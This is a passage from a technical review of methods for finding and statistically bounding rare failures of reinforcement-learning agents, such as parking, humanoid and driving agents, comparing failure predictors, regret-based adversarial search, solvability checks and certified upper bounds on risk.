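These figures use the finished agent's outcomes. Even INDAGO's simple classifier ranks scenarios 2 to 4 times better than chance, and DreamTest ranks them 3 to 9 times better. But an AUPRC of 0.12 means false alarms greatly outnumber real failures at most levels of recall. Predictions this imprecise are tolerable for choosing tests but would be a poor basis for declaring a scenario safe.

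Xu and colleagues also tried five sets of scenarios meant to lie outside the training distribution, and DreamTest had the highest average AUPRC on all of them.

| Set | DreamTest | Best other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, bays never used as targets | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Parking, more extreme starting positions | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| Humanoid, largest 20% of torso-height deviations | 0.298 | 0.231 |
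| Humanoid, largest 5% | 0.327 | 0.303 |
| DonkeyCar, most winding 20% of roads | 0.475 | 0.329 |

Most of these scores are higher than on ordinary scenarios, but the agent also fails more often on these tests, which raises AUPRC by itself. A second measure, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen pass, isn't affected by the failure rate. Guessing gives 0.5. DreamTest reached 0.80 to 0.83 on ordinary scenarios, but 0.75 on the winding roads and 0.63 on the unfamiliar bays.

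The Parking sets are the more demanding tests. The humanoid poses were the most extreme 20% of a random pool, so they are unusual but not strictly out-of-distribution. On the unfamiliar bays, where the log was least informative, the predictor ranked failures only a little better than chance.

To find out which parts of DreamTest matter, Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time. When they kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from the scenario, without imagining an episode, AUPRC on the recorded outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking, but hardly changed in Humanoid. They suggest that a humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it will fall, whereas a car can fail much later, such as at the tenth bend. Stopping the imagined episodes halfway made predictions worse in all three tasks, as did imagining only one episode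 per scenario.

DreamTest's imagined agent is an imperfect copy of the real one, learned from a log that also contains the actions of earlier versions of the agent. The copy accounts for only 64% of the variation in the DonkeyCar agent's actions. Xu and colleagues plan to try using the real policy inside the world model instead.

### New failures and old ones

In the tests, each method proposed 50 scenarios. Xu and colleagues counted a failure only if its scenario didn't match any recorded failure to four decimal places. They averaged the scores of ten separately trained predictors and tried each predictor with several searches. The table shows the best combinations.

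| New failures in 50 runs | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4 | fewer than 1 |

DreamTest's lead over the other predictors is statistically significant in Parking and DonkeyCar but not in Humanoid. Any good predictor beats random testing by a much larger margin, which is the stronger evidence that failures during training predict the finished agent's failures.

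The random result for DonkeyCar is odd. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, so 50 similar roads should have produced about six failures. The logged roads were probably harder than those the random generator produced.

No single search worked best everywhere. Hill climbing from recorded failures did best in Parking, while drawing 3,000 random roads and running the 50 with the highest scores did best in DonkeyCar. The genetic algorithm did badly there. Guided by DreamTest, it produced an average of 36.8 failures per campaign, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of recorded failures.

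The search returns these copies because it starts from recorded failures. If the predictor has learned the log well, a road on which the agent crashed in training already has a high score. A small change to the road usually lowers that score, so the search discards the change and eventually returns the original road. Xu and colleagues suggest that less accurate predictors may return fewer copies because errors in their scores move the search away from its starting point. The 3.8 new failures also covered only about one kind of behaviour, compared with nearly five for the random pool.

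INDAGO's evaluation counted every failure, whether or not it had already occurred in training. The 42 failures its genetic algorithm found in DonkeyCar may therefore include many copies of training failures, and Biagiola and Tonella's own measure showed that the agent behaved in nearly the same way across all 42. Training failures are still worth knowing about if the finished agent hasn't overcome them, but a tester can find those by replaying the training log, without a predictor.

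### Predictors trained on a different agent

An outside tester may have to use a predictor built for another agent. How well that predictor works is also a clue to whether failures come from the task or from the individual agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured how well such predictors work on three simulated tasks. In PredatorPrey, three agents try to catch a fourth. In CoopNavi, three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground. The table gives average precision, essentially the same measure as AUPRC.

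| Predictor | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on another agent | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Trained on the agent under test | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Trained on another agent, then updated during testing | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

For BipedalWalker, the other agent's failures were almost as useful for prediction, even though it had learned with a different algorithm. In CoopNavi, most of the predictive value was lost when the failures came from a different version of the same agents. The CoopNavi result is the clearest evidence against assuming that related agents fail alike, although the other version may not have been an earlier stage of the same training run.

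Yang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining the predictor on the test results after every 5,000 tests. They chose a fifth of the tests at random and the rest from scenarios that the predictor rated as likely failures. Without the random fifth, the PredatorPrey predictor trained mostly on scenarios it had selected itself, and by the end it flagged only 10% of the failures, down from 56% at the start. Updating also requires many tests; the results in the table took 150,000.

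With 10,000 tests, they did better by combining three ready-made predictors and adjusting only the weight of each. This raised average precision in CoopNavi to 0.54, compared with 0.21 for retraining. However, one of the three had been trained on the agent under test, so the task was mainly to find which predictor deserved the most weight. A tester without such a predictor would probably get lower precision.

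*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and individual effects in language models. It compared which problems a model gets better at in different runs of post-training, the training that follows initial training on text. Between runs from different families, the gains on individual problems had a median correlation of 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. The gains in an existing run predicted those in a new run better than anything the researchers could compute from the base model, but a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in gains.

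### Testing the hardest scenarios without a log

If failures mostly depend on the difficulty of the task, an engineer's judgement might replace the training log. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) propose Prior Random Testing. The engineer states which values make the task hardest, and the method tries those first while spreading its tests evenly. It doesn't learn from training or from the tests it has already run.

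Suppose only the angle at which the parking agent approaches the bay varies, from 0 to 90 degrees, and the tester has tried 10, 30 and 60. The next test is at or near 90, because 90 is the angle farthest from any earlier test. It is 30 degrees from the nearest one, while 45, the middle of the largest gap between tests, is 15 degrees away. Spacing tests evenly in this way favours the extremes, which in many control tasks are also the hardest scenarios. Where the middle is hardest, the method rearranges the range so that the middle takes the place of the edges. With several variables, it fills the largest gap in one of them, keeps the earlier tests close to the new value, and uses those to choose a value for the next variable.

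Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing and four other methods on agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzers, which repeatedly modify earlier tests. QD searches for varied behaviour, and G-Model trains a diffusion model to generate tests. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
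|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. The more elaborate methods often did worse than random testing, partly because the fuzzers and QD use the agent's reward to guide their search. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't help the search.

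The engineer's judgement can also be wrong. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, Lin and colleagues expected the bottom of the valley to be the hardest place to start, but the failures lay some way to the right. MDPFuzz found them by following the falling rewards, and needed less than a quarter as many tests.

In the three simpler tasks, Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms. Agents in the same task tended to fail in the same hard regions, whichever algorithm had trained them. This favours the explanation that a training log mostly shows where the task is hard, whichever agent it comes from. But the maps also contained isolated failures elsewhere, and the method finds those only by spacing its tests evenly, which is slow.

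Knowing that extremes are hard also helps less when there are many variables. A humanoid's starting pose has 47 variables, so there are about 140 trillion ways to set each to its highest or lowest value. An engineer can't tell which combinations will make the robot fall, but a log might help because it records the ones that did. In line with this, the advantage over random testing was smallest in Humanoid, where the differences from CureFuzz and QD weren't statistically significant.

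The comparison doesn't include a predictor trained on a log. Uesato and colleagues' predictor cut the tests needed to find a humanoid failure about 3,000-fold and Prior Random Testing cut them 2.4-fold, but the two studies used different agents with very different failure rates. These results suggest to me that the log adds most where a scenario has many interacting variables, but nobody has tested this directly.

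### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need an agent that fails far less often than the finished agents in Xu and colleagues' study, which failed in 1% to 13% of logged scenarios. Suppose an agent fails about once in 10,000 episodes. Ten million random episodes would then produce about 1,000 failures, a large and unbiased sample. Researchers would rerun each failing scenario, and a similar number of passing ones, perhaps 50 times without exploration noise. This would separate scenarios in which the agent usually fails from those in which it was unlucky once.

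They would then ask how well each of the following ranks these scenarios:

- a predictor trained on the agent's own log
- the same kind of predictor trained on the log of a second agent, which learned the same task from a different random start
- an engineer's written estimate of difficulty, fixed in advance

If the first two did equally well, the predictor would be learning about the task from the log, rather than about the agent. If the engineer's estimate matched both, the log would be unnecessary. If the agent's own log did clearly better, its failures during training would help predict the finished agent's failures. The researchers should also report how many of the 1,000 failures received low scores, since a tester relying on the log would miss those failures.

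The experiment would have to cover several agents and tasks, because existing results differ so much between tasks. It would take a lot of computation but would be feasible, since Uesato and colleagues' humanoid tests already ran for 8 million episodes.

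## Which method detects poor generalisation?

A tester who has collected 50 failures of the parking agent still can't tell whether it has learned to park, because some failures may have been bad luck and in others parking may have been impossible. The rest are evidence of poor generalisation, and the three approaches differ in how likely they are to find such failures.

### A slip, a generalisation failure or an impossible task

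Suppose the list includes these three failures:

- Slip: in a wide, dry bay like thousands it met in training, the agent clips the next car because of a burst of sensor noise. It parks there successfully 999 times in 1,000.
- Generalisation failure: both neighbouring bays are empty, and the agent drives across the painted lines into a post. It does this every time, although the extra room makes parking easier.
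- Impossible task: another car already occupies the target bay.

A tester can recognise a slip by running the same scenario again. In the two of their tasks where the simulator varies slightly between runs, Biagiola and Tonella ran each scenario ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. Uesato and colleagues' search stops at the first failure, so some of the falls it found may have been slips.

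A failure that recurs may still depend on an oddity of one scenario, so a stronger test keeps the suspected cause and changes everything else. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes such a test for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. If an agent analyses a data file but forgets to save the result, the tool builds three sibling tasks, such as a database query whose result the agent must also save. It then counts the siblings in which the agent makes the same mistake, ignoring other mistakes such as a wrong calculation. For the parking agent, the siblings would be other car parks with empty bays on both sides of the target.

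### Where the scenarios come from

Uesato and colleagues keep every test inside the scenario distribution. They tested the humanoid only on the same flat floor, so even a perfect predictor couldn't have found failures on a slope. The method therefore measures how reliable the agent is under the conditions it trained in.

The maze search isn't restricted to the training distribution, and Biagiola and Tonella point out that it produced mazes that were impossible under that distribution. Such mazes test generalisation, but without weights, the agent's failures in them can't show how often it will fail in use.

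A generative sampler is limited by the distribution it learned from. The intersection sampler, for example, learned to produce dangerous measurement errors, but all its scenarios contain the same intersection and two cars.

A test can use an optimiser and still stay within the training distribution. INDAGO's searches, for example, reject any edit to a scenario that breaks the rules under which the agent trained. In the parking task, the car must start within a set area, and in the driving task, no bend may exceed 170 degrees. A worst-case search is also limited to the settings it can change, so one that only moves walls won't reveal that the agent gets lost in dim light.

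Rare scenarios can be hard to distinguish from out-of-distribution ones. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal in grids with randomly scattered blocks. Random blocks could form corridors, but they almost never do. The agents coped well when the number of blocks went outside the training range, but they failed every trial in two human-designed mazes. An agent can therefore handle an out-of-distribution scenario easily and still fail when familiar parts are arranged in an unfamiliar way.

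### Regret

An optimiser that minimises reward can succeed by walling in the goal. In a related experiment, Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to push on the joints of a hopping robot. Once they lifted the limit on its strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. Ruderman and colleagues' wall removal was one way to show that their mazes weren't simply too hard. Another is to have the optimiser maximise regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done:

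regret(x) = highest expected reward that any policy can achieve in scenario x − the agent's expected reward in x

Suppose the reward in a maze is the number of times the agent reaches the goal before time runs out.

| Maze | Best achievable reward | Agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short corridor with one turn | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Long, winding maze | 3 | 1 | 2 |
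| Ordinary training maze | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Minimising reward selects the maze with the walled-in goal, where no agent could succeed, so the failure is uninformative. Maximising regret selects the short corridor. The agent does equally badly in the winding maze, but its regret is lower there because even a perfect navigator would score only 3. Dennis and colleagues note that regret tends to favour the easiest task that the agent fails and another agent can solve. This makes regret well suited to detecting poor generalisation, because a failure in a simple maze is harder to blame on the maze's difficulty.

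The best achievable reward is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. One network builds mazes, the agent in training (the protagonist) attempts them, and so does a rival called the antagonist. The builder and the antagonist both earn

estimated regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and the builder gets no reward, so it learns to build mazes that the antagonist can solve. PAIRED is meant to train better agents. Its protagonists solved 40% of trials in one of the two hand-designed mazes and 18% in the other. Agents trained against a builder that minimised reward solved 10% in the first and none in the second.

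A tester could use the same set-up with the protagonist held fixed, but should compare the two agents' average rewards so that chance failures aren't mistaken for weaknesses. PAIRED instead subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best, to reduce noise during training. Suppose two identical agents each solve a maze half the time, for a reward of 1. If each gets four runs, the antagonist's best reward is 0.94 on average and the protagonist's average is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 even though neither agent is better.

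### Searching for regret in a finished agent

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) tests agents that manage computer networks by searching for conditions that maximise regret, the gap between the achievable reward and the agent's reward. Earlier tools minimised the agent's reward and often found network outages in which no controller could have succeeded. The new tool, ReGuard, trains an adversary to propose a sequence of network conditions within limits that the operator sets. It then runs the agent and several established hand-written controllers under those conditions, and uses the highest reward from a hand-written controller as the achievable reward.

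One agent, Sage, decides how fast to send data. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, it slowed down sharply after each loss and delivered 94% less data than BBR, a hand-written controller. Across three agents with different jobs, performance in the worst scenarios was 43% to 64% lower than the best hand-written controller's.

No hand-written controller can beat the best possible policy, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the agent's true regret in that scenario. If the best hand-written controller scores 80 and the agent scores 30, the agent's regret is at least 50. Hè and colleagues also prove that the regret in the scenario ReGuard returns is within ε + δ of the worst case, where ε is how far the search fell short of its own optimum and δ is how far the hand-written controllers fall short of the best policy in the true worst case. A tester normally can't measure ε or δ, and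 so can't use the proof to decide when to stop searching.

The study also tested INDAGO, which uses a failure predictor to guide its search, on the same agents as ReGuard, which searches for the worst case. ReGuard found gaps 1.57 to 6 times as large as those found by its strongest competitor. Part of this lead arises because ReGuard maximises the gap, which is what the comparison measures, whereas INDAGO searches for likely failures.

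The repairs provide better evidence that ReGuard had found general weaknesses. One load-balancing agent, for example, kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. Hè and colleagues compared each agent's decisions with those of the controller that succeeded, and turned the differences into short rules that override the agent in risky situations. The rules also improved performance in scenarios from INDAGO and other tools, which Hè and colleagues had not used to write them. This would not have happened if the rules had fixed only the oddities of single scenarios.

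### Checking solvability by retraining

Most tasks lack decades of good hand-written controllers. Biagiola and Tonella used the agent itself as the reference, resuming its training on all the failing scenarios that INDAGO and its competitors had found. In all three tasks, the agent learned to succeed in these scenarios.

The agent's success after further training proves that the scenarios were solvable with its own sensors and controls, but not that the original failures came from poor generalisation, because the agent may have memorised the answers. If further training had failed, the scenarios might still have been solvable but hard to learn. Outside testers usually can't retrain the agent.

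### Comparing the agent with a planner

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that checks whether scenarios can be solved, using a planner with no information about the agent. AIProbe uses Latin hypercube sampling to spread 10,000 scenarios evenly over the range of each setting, rather than searching for failures, and then tries to solve each one.

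The planner estimates how many actions the goal requires, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, continues from wherever they lead, and backs up when it reaches a forbidden state such as a crash. If this fails, an exhaustive search checks whether the task is impossible. AIProbe records an agent error when the planner succeeds and the agent fails, and an environment error when no safe plan exists.

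Mehta and colleagues tested standard agents and deliberately flawed versions, which lacked some information about their surroundings and were trained with an incomplete reward. The tasks were avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu), flying a bird through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird) and crossing a grid without stepping on lava (Lava).

| Task | Solvable scenarios | Impossible scenarios | Standard agent's errors | Flawed agent's errors |
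|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 96 |
| CoopNavi | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

Without a solvability check, impossible grids in Lava count as failures of the agent. The standard agent failed in 6,815 grids, but none of them had a safe path. CureFuzz, which doesn't check solvability, reported about 214,000 failures of the same agent. The agent plans its route with an accurate model of the grid, so probably nearly all of those grids were impossible too.

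Counting an agent's errors can also be misleading. In ACAS Xu, the flawed agent made fewer errors than the standard one because it flew faster, covered more distance and so happened to avoid collisions. It had learned the task less well, but the scenarios didn't reveal this.

The planner needs a simulator that responds identically every time. In BipedalWalker, tiny numerical differences between runs made plans unrepeatable, so Mehta and colleagues could count failures but not identify their causes. The planner can also run out of time. In Flappy Bird, it left about 7,700 of the 10,000 scenarios undecided, even with an hour and a half for each.

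A planner of this kind can also retry a scenario using what it learned from earlier attempts. After hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, it can return to an earlier moment and brake before the pedestrian comes into view. The agent gets only one attempt and can't see the pedestrian behind the van. A safe plan therefore shows that success was physically possible, but a well-trained agent with the same sensors might still have failed.

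### What a competent driver would have avoided

Driving researchers judge whether an agent is responsible for a collision by comparing it with a model of a reasonable driver. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the "careful and competent driver" standard from a UN regulation, and hold the agent responsible only if this driver would have avoided the collision. Their system, CARS, trains a generative model of an aggressive vehicle to cause collisions for which the agent is responsible.

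On recorded city traffic, the main driver model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced, about twice the share for the best competing generator. Under two other versions of the standard, the figures were 79.7% and 97.1%. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the agent is responsible depends on which model the tester picks.

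The share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the driver model relies on braking, which resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles meet from the side. Steering might therefore have prevented some of the collisions that the model couldn't avoid.

The test used to decide whether a collision was avoidable can change the result. Rempe and colleagues classified most of STRIVE's collisions as avoidable, but Xiao and colleagues found that few were avoidable under any of their driver models. The studies tested different planners, which may explain part of the gap. But they also tested avoidability differently. STRIVE searches for a safe path using the future movements of every other vehicle, while the driver models have to react as those vehicles move.

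Simpler checks are available. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if at any moment the car had 5 metres of free space to one side, or more clear road ahead than

stopping distance = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second, this is 18.8 metres. A single such moment is enough, so a car with open road early in the run passes the test even if nothing could have saved it later. The paper itself calls the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) instead runs an expert driving policy through each generated scenario. If the expert gets through safely, the scenario was solvable, but if it crashes, a better driver might still have succeeded.

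### A rival trained on the agent's own tests

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, which needs neither a planner nor an expert. CureFuzz tests the agent for two hours while Delta records every state, action and reward. A second agent, the challenger, then learns from these records without any new runs. For another two hours, Delta starts both agents from the same states and reports each state from which the challenger earns more reward.

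The challenger can beat the agent it learned from because it can combine good decisions from many recorded episodes. Delta reported about 2,500 states per task on average, 50% more than the best of three other search methods that used the same challenger.

Most of these states may not be failures. In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per time step, and Delta reports a state even if the challenger reaches the hilltop just one step sooner. A difference can also be due to chance, so for a hopping robot in random wind, the developers ran both agents five times from each state and required a statistically significant difference. Delta then reported 88 states, compared with 1,739 without wind, though the repeated runs also left time to test fewer states.

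Delta is likely to miss skills that an agent lacks entirely. If the parking agent hits something in every half-empty car park, the records contain no successful example, and the challenger will probably fail there too, leaving the estimated regret close to zero. The developers interpret a challenger that can't do better as evidence that the agent is near-optimal, but the result would be the same if both agents lacked the same skill. Delta is better suited to finding cases where the agent succeeds from one starting state and fails from a similar one.

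The developers also retrained the agents on the challengers' better runs. For the hopping robot, this cut failures in the known failing scenarios from 154 to 40. A new two-hour search still found 106 failures, so the robot had improved, but by less than its results on the old scenarios suggested.

### Is worst-case search the only way?

Ruderman and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis has an important role in showing where agents have failed to generalise, but other methods can show this too. Two hand-designed mazes were enough to reveal poor generalisation in Dennis and colleagues' agents, and AIProbe found hundreds of errors in solvable tasks by spreading its tests evenly. Failure predictors can also help outside the training distribution, although DreamTest ranked failures only slightly better than chance in bays the agent had never used.

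Worst-case search is better at finding failures that depend on a combination of settings nobody would think to try. In CoopNavi, AIProbe's 10,000 scenarios covered about one in 100 million possible combinations, whereas an optimiser can approach a bad combination step by step.

| Method | Where scenarios come from | What it optimises | What it produces | What this shows about generalisation | Main cost |
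|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues' predictor | Draws from the scenario distribution | Predicted chance of failure | Failures, a risk estimate | Weaknesses inside the distribution | A training log, few new runs |
| INDAGO | Edited scenarios that obey the training rules | Predicted chance of failure | Varied failures | Weaknesses inside the distribution, solvable if retraining succeeds | A training log, 5 to 30 seconds of search per scenario |
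| Diffusion sampler | A model trained on draws from the distribution | Closeness to failure | Many kinds of failure | Weaknesses within what the distribution varies | 50,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Maze search | Edited walls | Low reward | Mazes where the agent gets lost | Weaknesses outside the distribution, if the maze is solvable | Several runs per maze tried |
| ReGuard | Network conditions within set limits | Regret | Avoidable failures and their size | Weaknesses where a known controller does better | Runs of the agent and every reference controller |
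| AIProbe | An even spread over all settings | Nothing | Agent errors, impossible tasks | Weaknesses in tasks a planner can solve | 10,000 runs, up to 1.5 hours of planning per scenario |
| Delta | Edited starting states | Regret and novelty | States where a challenger does better | Uneven skill, but rarely a missing one | Four hours of runs, plus training a challenger |

These methods can work together. Suppose an optimiser finds that the parking agent hits a post when both neighbouring bays are empty. The tester reruns the scenario 20 times and the agent hits the post every time, so the failure is repeatable. A planner using only the car's sensor data can park there without difficulty, so the task is possible. The tester then builds ten other car parks with empty neighbouring bays, and the agent fails in eight, which is strong evidence of a generalisation failure. To estimate how many collisions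 this failure will cause, the tester still has to find out how often drivers use half-empty car parks.

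## What does it show when a search finds few failures or none?

If an agent passes N random tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate, but a search that finds no failures gives no such bound because its tests don't come from the scenario distribution. Kohli and colleagues point out that many image classifiers looked robust under weak attacks but misclassified essentially every image under stronger ones.

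Agents that never fail in random testing can still differ greatly in reliability. When Uesato and colleagues used random testing to compare 50 versions of a humanoid agent, 36 never fell. The results gave no reason to prefer one of the 36 to another, although some were far more reliable than others.

### A group of failures that the predictor overlooks

In the earlier example, the agent fails in 1% of hard scenarios and almost never in easy ones. Suppose it also always fails in a hidden group that makes up 0.01% of scenarios, but the predictor gives this group the same score as easy scenarios. The tester chooses tests with the square-root proposal.

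| | Hard | Easy | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios | 1% | 98.99% | 0.01% |
| True chance of failure | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Predictor's score | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Share of the tests | 50% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The true risk is about 0.0002, and half of it comes from the hidden group. A campaign of 1,000 tests has only about a 5% chance of including a hidden scenario. The 95% of campaigns without one have about five failures, all in hard scenarios, and give an estimate of about 0.0001, half the true risk. In a campaign that includes one, the hidden scenario adds 1.99/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.0021, about ten times the true risk. The average estimate over all campaigns is still right, since 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0021 ≈ 0.0002.

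Running more tests can make a wrong estimate look more convincing. With 10,000 tests, about 60% of campaigns still miss the hidden group. Those campaigns give estimates close to 0.0001 with a standard error of about 0.000014, so the true risk is about seven standard errors away. The tester calculates the standard error from the failures in the sample, so it can't account for a kind of failure that never appeared.

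A failure search is even less likely to reach the hidden group. About ten of every 1,000 candidates are hard scenarios, and the candidate the predictor scores highest is nearly always one of them. Suppose engineers fix the agent's failures in hard scenarios and repeat the search with the old predictor, and the agent passes 1,000 tests. The tester can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 0.3% of hard scenarios, which therefore add less than 0.00003 to the risk. But the tester has learned nothing about the other 99% of scenarios, and the agent still fails about once in 10,000 episodes.

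### How well the safeguards work

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that underrates some failures will often make the estimate too low. They argue that their predictors had good coverage, because estimates would have varied wildly if the tests had badly undersampled any kind of failure. They could check this against true failure rates from millions of random episodes. However, their main test accepted any estimate within a factor of 3 of the truth. In the example above, about 98% of campaigns with 10,000 tests would meet that standard, even though most of them miss half the risk. The predictor also beat random testing at tighter tolerances, so it is less likely that they missed a large group of failures in those two tasks.

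They also argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger. Overestimation helps only if it raises the hidden group's score relative to the others, which should happen if the weaker agents also failed in that group. It won't help with a failure that appeared late in training, and many of the failures in Xu and colleagues' reruns were in scenarios that the agent had once passed.

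The humanoid's memory-based predictor, which scores unfamiliar poses at about one half, offers better protection. If the hidden group scored one half, about 34 of the 1,000 tests would come from it, each failure would have a weight of about 0.003, and the estimate would be close to the true value. But the predictor measures similarity using features learned from the log, so hidden scenarios that resemble familiar safe ones in those features still get low scores. The driving predictor was an ordinary network without this safeguard.

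The last safeguard is to run random tests in parallel. If they produce several failures, the tester uses their estimate, and otherwise uses the predictor's. With the budget split equally, this never takes more than twice as many episodes as random testing alone, but it doesn't limit how wrong the estimate can be. In the example, five failures would take about 25,000 random tests, so a tester who runs 1,000 of each kind will almost always report the predictor's estimate, which is usually half the true risk. For the median humanoid, five falls would take about 550,000 random episodes.

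### Bayesian safety validation

A tester without a training log can learn where the failures are from the tests themselves. Moss and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untested scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty grows with distance from earlier tests. Each round of their method runs three tests:

- one where the model is most uncertain,
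- one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and
- one drawn from the region where the model predicts failure.

The exploratory tests matter most for coverage. On a practice problem with two separate failure regions, using all 90 tests on boundaries gave a risk estimate with an average error of 94%. Splitting the 90 tests among all three kinds cut the error to 4%.

Each scenario for the runway detector is defined by two numbers, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests. Moss and colleagues estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, so the same number of random tests would have produced about six misses.

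This estimate is only as accurate as the fitted model. When a scenario always has the same outcome, the method uses the real tests only to fit the model, then calculates the risk from the model's predictions at 250,000 grid points. It therefore counts an undiscovered failure region as safe. With only two settings, each running from 0 to 1, 1,000 evenly spaced tests are about 0.03 apart, so they can miss a square with sides of 0.01, which covers 0.01% of the area. The gaps widen quickly as the number of settings increases, and the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of tests.

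### Certifying an upper bound

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, wants a claim that remains valid when the model of the failures is wrong. Its paper *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a procedure with three stages, called find, target and certify. A Gaussian process first finds the region where failures seem likely. The tester then draws a share α of the tests from that region and the rest from the ordinary scenario distribution, and finally calculates an upper bound on the risk.

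Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive the bound:

upper bound = average weighted outcome + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted outcomes, β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and W is the largest possible weight, which is 1/(1 − α) because a share 1 − α of the tests is random. The last term doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the bound stays above zero even if every test passes.

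Suppose the repaired agent passes 1,000 tests, half of them random, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of error. The first two terms are zero. The last is 7 × 2 × 3.69 / (3 × 999), or about 0.017, so the tester can claim only that the agent fails in less than about 1.7% of episodes. That claim is true despite the hidden group, but 1,000 random passes would support a limit of 0.3%. To lower the limit to 0.02%, the tester would need about 86,000 passes with this method and 15,000 with random testing. Random tests therefore give a lower limit when the agent never fails in testing.

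The method does better when it finds enough failures to measure the risk precisely. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor with a hand-written controller that had to stay within certain heights. After a million tests, their upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, with a one-in-a-million chance that the bound was wrong. Random testing gave a bound of 1.43%, and the true rate was about 1.37%. The Gaussian process had missed some failures, but the bound still held. Their other system, a cruise control, failed in 0.85% of scenarios. Both rates are far above those of an agent ready for deployment, so the experiments don't show how much the method helps when failures are rare.

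The guarantee requires independent tests and a formula for the probability of each scenario under both distributions. DNV adds that the simulator must represent the real system well enough and the scenario distribution must match real use.

### Assuming that harder scenarios are always more dangerous

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that an estimate can be badly wrong without any visible sign. The parking agent from the cross-entropy example hits the wall when its distance reading is at least 4 standard deviations too long. Suppose it also hits a post when the reading is at least 4 standard deviations too short, which happens just as often. If the tester centres the proposal on +4, collisions with the wall are common, but a reading at least 4 too short is at least 8 standard deviations from the centre and comes up about 6 times in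 10^16 tests, so the estimate settles at half the true risk. In an experiment with two failure regions, a cross-entropy method with one bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%.

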